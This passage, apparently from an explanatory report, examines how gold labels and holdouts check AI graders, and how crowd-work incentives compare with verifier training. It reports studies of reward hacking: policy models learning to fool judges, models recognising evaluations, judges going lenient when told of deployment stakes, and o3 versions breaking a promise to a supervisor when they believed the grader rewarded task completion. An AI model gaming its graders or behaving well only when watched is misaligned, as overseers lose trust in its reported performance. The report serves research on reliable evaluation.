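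Other projects have taken precautions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes about 50 revisions of a judge's prompt, during which agreement with human reviewers rose from a kappa of 0.37 to 0.55. The kappa for the same prompt could vary by about 0.13 between runs, more than two-thirds of the gain. The researchers therefore tested one change at a time, used extra items to check that changes carried over, and rejected edits that gave the right score for the wrong reason. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used 24 validation tasks to choose a prompt for a research agent. On 500 new tasks, the prompt raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was smaller than on the 24 tasks, which the paper attributes to choosing the prompt on a small sample with a noisy judge.

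An automatic search can find even cruder ways to fit the gold answers. One of Wahi's early systems tried to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The search replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge stopped producing ratings and the software entered a 3 every time. Since 3 was close to the human average, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder. Like the labels from the worker who marked almost every website G, the constant 3s scored well but gave no information about the items.

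Wahi later revised a judge over six rounds on the same 54 code directories and found that only the last change, which made the judge explain its reasons before scoring, helped. Exact matches rose from 23 directories to 28 in that round. Even if the judge kept all its earlier matches, a change this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The average error also fell, from 0.72 to 0.57, but without a test on new directories it's hard to know how much of the improvement would last.

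### A holdout that survives more than one look

The standard precaution is to split the gold into a working set, which the developer studies while revising the prompt, and a holdout, which the developer doesn't see until the end. Wahi's system freezes this split at the start. The models that revise prompts never see the holdout cases, and the software releases only the overall pass rate.

Small holdouts provide little evidence, however. In Wahi's largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 working cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases. Most of Wahi's other holdouts had four to eight cases, and Wahi treats them as a check for gross failure.

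Even a pass rate can leak information if the developer looks at it after every revision and lets it guide the next one. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this using random data with random yes-or-no labels, so no method could predict new labels better than chance. They picked 500 attributes, out of 10,000, that seemed related to the labels in both a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each. A simple rule combining the 500 scored over 63% on both sets, though its true accuracy was 50%.

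Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. For a developer revising a grading prompt, it would work like this:

1. The developer submits a version of the prompt, and the program calculates its accuracy on the working set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the working-set score. The developer learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
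3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering and the developer needs a new holdout.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single holdout item has much influence on its replies. A prompt that scores 86% on the working set and 84% on the holdout would get the reply "86%". One that scores 91% and 83% would get a reply near 83% and use up part of the budget. In the random-data experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In theory, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number that reveal overfitting can grow only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out this limit.

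The guarantee is of little use with a few hundred expert labels. Even with a budget of one, the theorem requires a holdout of about 1.3 million items to ensure with 95% probability that 50 successive replies are within 10 points of the truth. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiments and note that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. But small sets are still a problem with looser settings. If the working set and the holdout have 200 items each, a prompt that is right 80% of the time will show a gap of more than 4 points between its accuracy on the two sets about a third of the time by chance, and such gaps would soon exhaust the budget.

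A second method from the same paper suits small sets better, because it answers only yes or no. Suppose the developer asks after each revision whether the holdout score is more than 10 points below the working-set score, and retires the holdout at the first "yes". Each new version then follows only "no" answers, which the developer could have written down beforehand, so the versions are as independent of the holdout as if the developer had chosen them in advance. With 400 holdout items and 20 versions, the chance that any holdout score is off by 10 points or more is at most 1.3%.

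It is less clear how much damage repeated checking does in practice. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies AI agents that repeatedly test models on one validation set. It acknowledges that the measured and true results can differ widely in principle, and tries to explain why the gap stays small in ordinary machine learning research. But such research often has thousands of validation examples, and a developer with 100 expert labels has much less protection.

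A holdout can also go out of date without anyone looking at it. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, recalibrated a judge at Meta that assessed code changes written by an AI agent. They labelled each change by whether developers had merged or abandoned it. They revised the prompt using 125 changes, chose the best version using 27 others and kept a separate test set. On 17 recent test changes, agreement with the outcomes rose from 0.16 to 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance. On 16 changes from an earlier version of the agent's workflow, it fell from 0.50 to −0.02. The samples are very small, but a team with only the old test set would have rejected the judge that did better on current work.

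A team can get fresh labels with almost no extra effort by recording whether developers keep or abandon code, but some of these labels are wrong because developers sometimes abandon good code that duplicates other work. Shahidi and colleagues used a second model to filter the training labels. It saw both the code and the outcome, and set aside labels it couldn't explain. When they deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels, filtering reduced the share of wrong ones only from 25% to 20%. Outcome labels can supplement expert gold labels, but they are too noisy to replace them.

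### Can a grader tell a test from live work?

A model without memory could still recognise a gold item from its appearance. Benchmark questions often have a tidy format, and planted errors may stand out from the surrounding text. If a grader checked such items more carefully, its gold score would overstate its accuracy on live work, just as a human worker's does when the worker recognises the gold items.

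Researchers have measured test recognition in some detail, but for models under evaluation. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of AI systems at work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. In random pairs of one test transcript and one live transcript, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. Li and colleagues regard this as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because they asked directly and chose the questions that worked best for each model.

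Even the best of these models would have trouble finding rare gold items. Assuming its ratings follow bell curves, a model at 89% that caught 80% of the gold items would also flag about 19% of the live items. If one item in 100 were gold, only about 4% of the flagged items would be gold.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that strengthened or weakened models' awareness of being tested, and the effects varied in size and direction between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Even so, it mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

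These experiments concern a different kind of recognition from the one that would spoil a verifier's gold set. A grader might notice that the model it is grading was taking a test without knowing whether its own grading is being checked. No published study appears to have measured whether graders can recognise the gold items used to check them, or whether they grade those items differently.

The closest study of graders themselves, *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), tests how they respond to stakes. Three judge models labelled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, then repeated the test with one of three statements added: that low scores would lead to the evaluated model being retrained, that low scores would lead to it being shut down, or that high scores would lead to it being released to millions of users. In the largest shift the paper highlights, DeepSeek-R1-32B's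 rate of "unsafe" verdicts on subtly harmful responses fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when the prompt mentioned release. Its written reasoning never referred to the consequences.

The average effect is less convincing. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts towards leniency of 2.2 to 3.5 points across two safety benchmarks. But the average in their detailed results is 2.7 points on HarmBench and only 0.5 on WildGuard, where one judge became slightly stricter. The experiment shows that a sentence about consequences can influence a judge's verdicts in some settings. All the judges were open-weight models, and none had to work out from an item's appearance that it was a test.

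A developer can make recognition almost impossible by drawing the gold items at random from live outputs and having experts label them after the verifier has graded them. As in the audit of ordinary work, nothing marks an item as gold when the verifier sees it. For gold from benchmarks or planted errors, the developer can at least check whether the test set-up affects the verdicts by sending the same outputs through both the test software and the live system. If the verdicts differ more often than they do between two live runs, something about the test set-up is influencing the verifier.

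## Pay, training and who responds to the check

Gold questions can improve a worker's answers even if they never catch anyone, because a worker who expects a check has a reason to take care. Jin and colleagues point out that of two workers with the same expertise, the more motivated one is more likely to give good answers. The number of gold questions needed to motivate workers depends mainly on what they stand to gain or lose, whereas the number needed to measure accuracy depends on the margin of error the requester will accept.

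### When effort pays

Suppose that a worker needs at least 1 cent to make looking at a photograph properly worth the effort. A worker who looks properly is right 90% of the time, and one who only glances is right 50% of the time. The requester checks some answers at random, pays 10 cents for each checked answer that is right, and pays a small fixed amount for every unchecked answer.

On a checked photograph, the careful worker earns 9 cents on average and the careless one earns 5, so the reward at stake is 4 cents. Taking care is worthwhile if

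chance of a check × reward at stake > cost of effort.

The requester therefore has to check more than a quarter of the answers. Doubling the payment to 20 cents would reduce this to an eighth.

Being careful gains a worker less than the full payment, because careless answers are sometimes right. If 85% of the photographs showed no shoe, a worker who always answered "not a shoe" would earn 8.5 cents on average for a checked photograph. Looking properly would add only half a cent, too little to make the effort worthwhile even if every answer were checked. Gold questions also fail to deter carelessness if workers recognise them, because the workers then know that no other answers will be checked.

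### Why paying for agreement can backfire

Checking an answer requires someone who knows the correct one, so researchers have looked for ways to reward people without checks. Peer-prediction schemes reward each person according to how their answers compare with other people's answers to the same items. If everyone else works carefully and reports honestly, each person is better off doing the same.

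Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed that these schemes can also reward people for agreeing without doing the work. Their main example is students who grade each other's essays. In their model, a student can read an essay, which takes effort and gives useful evidence of its quality, or glance at it, which takes no effort and reveals something like its length. In the simplest version of the model, what a glance reveals is unrelated to quality but looks the same to every student.

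Suppose half the essays deserve a pass and half are long. Students who read an essay grade it correctly 90% of the time, so two readers agree on 82% of essays. Two students who pass the long essays and fail the short ones agree on all of them. Some schemes subtract the agreement expected by chance, which is 50% here. If full agreement is worth 10 points, readers then earn 3.2 points per essay and have to do the reading, while students who go by length earn 5. The correction stops students from gaining by giving every essay the same grade, but they can still gain by using a shared cue that varies from essay to essay.

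The general proof shows that for any scheme that works without advance knowledge of how people's information is distributed, there is a possible setting in which an effortless cue follows exactly the same statistical pattern as the evidence from careful reading. The scheme receives the same pattern of reports either way, so it pays the same rewards, and everyone is better off saving the effort. This proves that such settings exist, but not that people will settle on the effortless cue. Gao and colleagues cite mixed experimental results, with people reporting honestly in some studies and coordinating on uninformative answers in another.

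They then considered adding a limited number of checks by a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant. On unchecked essays, students could either receive a fixed reward or take part in a peer-prediction scheme. Suppose a student earns 10 points for matching the assistant's grade on a checked essay, and the effort of reading it is equivalent to losing 1 point.

| Average points per essay | Everyone reads | Everyone goes by length |
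|---|---|---|
| Assistant checks the essay | 9 | 5 |
| No check, peer scheme | 3.2 | 5 |
| Cost of effort | −1 | 0 |

If students get a fixed reward for unchecked essays, only the checks affect their choice, and the assistant has to check a quarter of the essays, as in the photograph example. Under the peer scheme, students are better off all reading than all going by length only if the assistant checks more than 48% of the essays. Persuading one student to start reading while the others still go by length takes checks on more than 67%, because that student would agree with the others only by chance and would earn nothing on unchecked essays.

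Gao and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the fixed reward never requires more checks than any peer-prediction scheme of this general type that they knew of. It also gives a stronger guarantee, because it makes careful, honest grading each student's best choice whatever the others do, while the peer schemes can only make it the outcome that suits everyone best.

The result assumes that people care about their average reward, take the same approach to every item and face the same chance of a check whatever they report. The trusted grades can be noisy but must be unbiased. The model includes only the cost of checks, not the cost of rewards, which is reasonable when the rewards are course marks but not when they are cash.

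### Double or nothing

A requester who uses gold questions must also decide how pay should depend on them. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposed a rule that encourages workers to skip questions they aren't sure about. In one version, with three gold questions hidden in the task, the reward starts at 10 cents. It doubles for each gold question the worker gets right, up to 80 cents, stays the same for each one the worker skips, and drops to zero if the worker gets any of them wrong.

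If a worker is 70% sure of an answer, giving it multiplies the expected reward by 0.7 × 2, or 1.4, so answering is better than skipping. If the worker is only 40% sure of the best option, answering multiplies the expected reward by 0.8, so skipping is better. The requester can set the dividing line at any confidence level T by multiplying the reward by 1/T instead of 2 for a right answer.

Shah and Zhou add the modest requirement that a worker whose attempted gold answers are all wrong should get the minimum payment. They prove that only their rule meets this requirement and also makes it best to answer exactly when confidence is above T. The rule also pays random guessers very little. With ten yes-or-no gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, a guesser earns less than a tenth of a cent on average, compared with 40 cents under a rule that pays 8 cents for each right answer.

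However, the rule is harsh on good workers. A worker who answers all ten gold questions, with a 90% chance of getting each one right, has a 65% chance of earning nothing. One mistake in the answer key would wipe out the pay of everyone who answered that question correctly. In tests on Mechanical Turk with over 900 worker-task pairs, Shah and Zhou found that data quality often at least doubled for the same money or less. They call these experiments preliminary.

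### Who has something at stake?

Checking a quarter of a frozen verifier's verdicts doesn't make it more accurate than checking none, because it gains nothing from being right or from being careless. The incentive condition therefore doesn't apply, and the developer needs only enough trusted labels to measure the verifier's accuracy. To get more careful grading, the developer can change the model's settings directly, for example by letting it reason longer before giving a verdict.

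A verifier that trains on trusted labels does respond to them. The parallel with pay is quite close, because Shah and Zhou's payment rule is a proper scoring rule, and they note that most of the error measures used to train machine learning models are too. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to check answers to mathematics problems. After training, it passed 62% of the right answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, up from 49%. The share of its passes that were right also rose, from 68% to 73%.

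The policy model responds to the verifier's verdicts and usually isn't given the gold items. Suppose a policy model is correct on 20% of its outputs, and a verifier passes 95% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. Suppose also that training on the verdicts shifts the wrong outputs towards a form that the verifier passes 60% of the time, without making any more outputs correct.

| Out of 1,000 outputs | Before training | After training |
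|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that pass | 190 | 190 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 40 | 480 |
| Pass rate | 23% | 67% |
| Share of passes that are right | 83% | 28% |
| Wrong outputs passed, according to the old gold set | 5% | 5% |

The pass rate has almost tripled, although the policy model is no better. The verifier hasn't changed, so it still passes 5% of the wrong outputs in the old gold set, but it passes a much larger share of the new wrong outputs. Correcting the pass rate with the old error rates would give an estimate that 69% of the outputs are right, when the true figure is still 20%.

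Keeping the gold set secret helps when graders might recognise it, but it doesn't prevent this problem, because the grader stays the same while the items change.

### Measurements before and after training

Several recent experiments measured this effect, mostly on mathematics problems, where stored answers can serve as trusted labels. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, and used hidden correct answers only to audit the results. The set-up kept accuracy low by limiting the model's reasoning. Over three runs on 1,319 test questions, the pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the pass rate didn't inflate.

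Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used separate, frozen judges and tested 12 combinations of judge and policy model, again on school mathematics. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it passed 80% of right answers at the start.

| Experiment | Wrong answers passed, before → after | Policy model's accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, model judging itself | 65% → 91% | 21% → 20% |
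| Wang, small policy, 1.5B judge | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Wang, small policy, 3B judge | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Wang, small policy, 7B judge | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Wang, larger policy, 7B judge | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

The judge sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. None of the 12 combinations improved accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points at any stage. When trained on correct answers instead, the larger policy model improved by 5.4 points, so the judges do seem to have caused its lack of improvement. The smaller policy model didn't clearly improve with correct answers either, so its lack of improvement may have had other causes.

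These policy models are small by current standards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when a larger model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was trained with a weaker frozen judge. Accuracy on competition-style mathematics first rose to 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the correct answers. When a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided, the correlation lasted much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%. Training on correct answers raised accuracy to 77.3%. The critic needed a word limit because in early trials without one it won almost every time by writing at length.

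Outside mathematics, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a verifier that marked the answers against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models regraded the criteria for which the policy model had newly gained credit. With a weak verifier, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The three models are an imperfect standard, but the model trained with the weak verifier also got worse on an outside medical benchmark after step 200.

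Training a model against a verifier doesn't always make the verifier less accurate. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared model judges with human labels on 100 answers to factual questions from before training and 100 from after it. Most judges agreed with the human labels more often on the later answers, and the judge used in training reached 95% agreement. The paper suggests that training made the answers more definite and so easier to grade. With only 100 answers, the margin of error on that 95% is about 4 points, and if few answers are wrong, a rise in the rate of false passes may barely change overall agreement.

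The damage depends partly on how many answers are wrong. Zhou points out that the pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of outputs that are wrong. When the model could reason at length and started at 84% accuracy, the gap after training was only 9 points, compared with 74 when its reasoning was restricted. The risk to developers is therefore greatest on tasks that their models usually fail.

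### What the old gold can still predict

Gold labels from before training can still help a developer choose a verifier. In Wang's experiments, judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones at the start generally passed fewer additional wrong ones by the end. The rank correlation was −0.69, but with only 12 combinations its true strength is very uncertain. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues' strong verifier had also agreed with the reference models more often (92%) than the weak one had (76% to 83%).

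A first check can also show that a verifier is unfit for use. *PROBE* (2026) used a model judge as part of the reward for following certain policies. When two of the paper's authors labelled 208 cases, they found violations in about 20%, while the judge reported them in 77%. The judge raised 121 false alarms and missed only four violations. A few dozen labels would have been enough to reveal a difference that large.

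But a better gold score doesn't guarantee better training. Huang and colleagues' verifier improved on labelled answers. When it was used in training, however, the rewards it gave rose sharply after about 450 steps, and the trusted score for the policy model's current outputs later fell. GPT-4o supplied the trusted labels, and its verdicts had closely matched those of two people on 1,000 examples. The original model, which had scored lower on the labelled answers, remained reliable throughout the training run that used it. So did a different verifier that gave verdicts without writing out its reasoning.

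Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found that a more detailed test can predict how a verifier will fail. They trained models to explain decisions made by access rules, where a program can calculate exactly which reasons matter. Before training, they gave each verifier texts of known quality and recorded how often it preferred the worse of two, and whether its scores were generally too high or too low. One verifier preferred the worse text 21% of the time and scored too generously. Training on its scores brought the reported reward to 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Together with a short trial run, the test predicted which verifiers would harm the model and which would merely stop improving it. It didn't reliably predict the amount of harm when the researchers repeated the experiment with other models and settings.

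### Models that side with their grader

A policy model can change its outputs to suit a verifier without representing the verifier, because training reinforces whatever passes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models also act on beliefs about what a grader rewards. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

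They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims. In one pair, the first copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the second copy learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

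| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it saw any of the documents. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described leadership as wanting the task finished. This resembles a worker who is careful only with the work the requester checks.

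The late version also followed the grader's supposed preferences more often on neutral questions of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while results for conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. In a separate test on short programming tasks, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

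The growth was small or uncertain on some tasks, and the documents may have made one authority more memorable than another for reasons unrelated to training. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but often failed for the model trained to please users. The results describe unfinished versions of o3, not the model OpenAI released.

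Even so, they suggest that something like deterrence can occur with machines, with the policy model in the worker's place. If a model behaves well only where it expects grading, the developer needs to choose live outputs for labelling only after the model has produced them, the same safeguard needed with workers who recognise gold questions.

### Labelling current outputs

The obvious remedy for outdated gold is to regularly label a random sample of the policy model's current outputs. This can require few labels if the verifier has failed badly. In the worked example, 83% of the outputs the verifier passed were right before training and 28% were right afterwards. If an expert labels 20 passed outputs and the developer raises an alarm when half or fewer are right, the test will give the correct result about 99% of the time, both before and after training.

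A slow decline is much harder to detect. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point fall from that peak, a developer would need about 8,000 labelled outputs from the peak and another 8,000 from after the fall, drawn as separate random samples. Regular labelling can therefore prevent a disaster more easily than it can find the best moment to stop. A developer who keeps adjusting the training in response to the labels also needs fresh labels for the final evaluation, as does one who repeatedly tunes a prompt on one gold set.

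Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper way to tell when to check the verifier. They compared how likely the policy model was to produce certain good answers with and without seeing the marking criteria. The gap closely followed the stronger models' scores, and with weak verifiers it stopped shrinking around when real progress stopped. Measuring the gap requires no labels, so a developer could use it to decide when to pay for some.

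Accuracy on a sample can also rise for reasons other than better knowledge. In 11 of Wang's 12 combinations, the outputs produced during training became more accurate at first. In the four cases Wang examined, this happened mostly because the model gave its most likely answer more consistently, and that answer was right barely more often than before. Comparing accuracy before and after training requires using the same method to produce answers both times.

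The labels also have to come from a source that the new outputs don't mislead. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated a strong model as the gold standard and trained smaller judges on its labels. Policy models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring got very high scores from the gold standard, but they had learned to produce outputs that misled both the gold standard and the judges. One of them, based on an 8-billion-parameter model, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to another model judge. Human experts can be misled too. Zhou cites earlier work in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people evaluating them.

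Agreement among several judges is a weak substitute for trusted labels. Zhou had judges from three model families regrade the same model's wrong answers, and the share that all three accepted rose from 44% before training to 55% afterwards. Training directly on the panel's unanimous verdicts didn't solve the problem. As in the essay example, rewarding agreement also rewards any cue the judges share. Zhou had more success making the judge work out its own answer before using the one it was grading, which cut the share of wrong answers it passed from 72% to 1%. This depends on the judge being able to solve the problem itself.

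Developers could also include the expert labels in the reward, so that the policy model responds to them directly. Only cancelling the reward for wrong outputs that experts catch would do little. If experts checked 1% of passes, a wrong output would still receive 99% of its former average reward. To reduce that average to zero, the penalty for each wrong pass they caught would have to be 99 times the reward for an ordinary pass. Penalties that large and rare would make training erratic, and a single labelling mistake would heavily punish a right answer. Smaller penalties would require experts to check a much larger share of the outputs, which is the work automatic verifiers are supposed to avoid.
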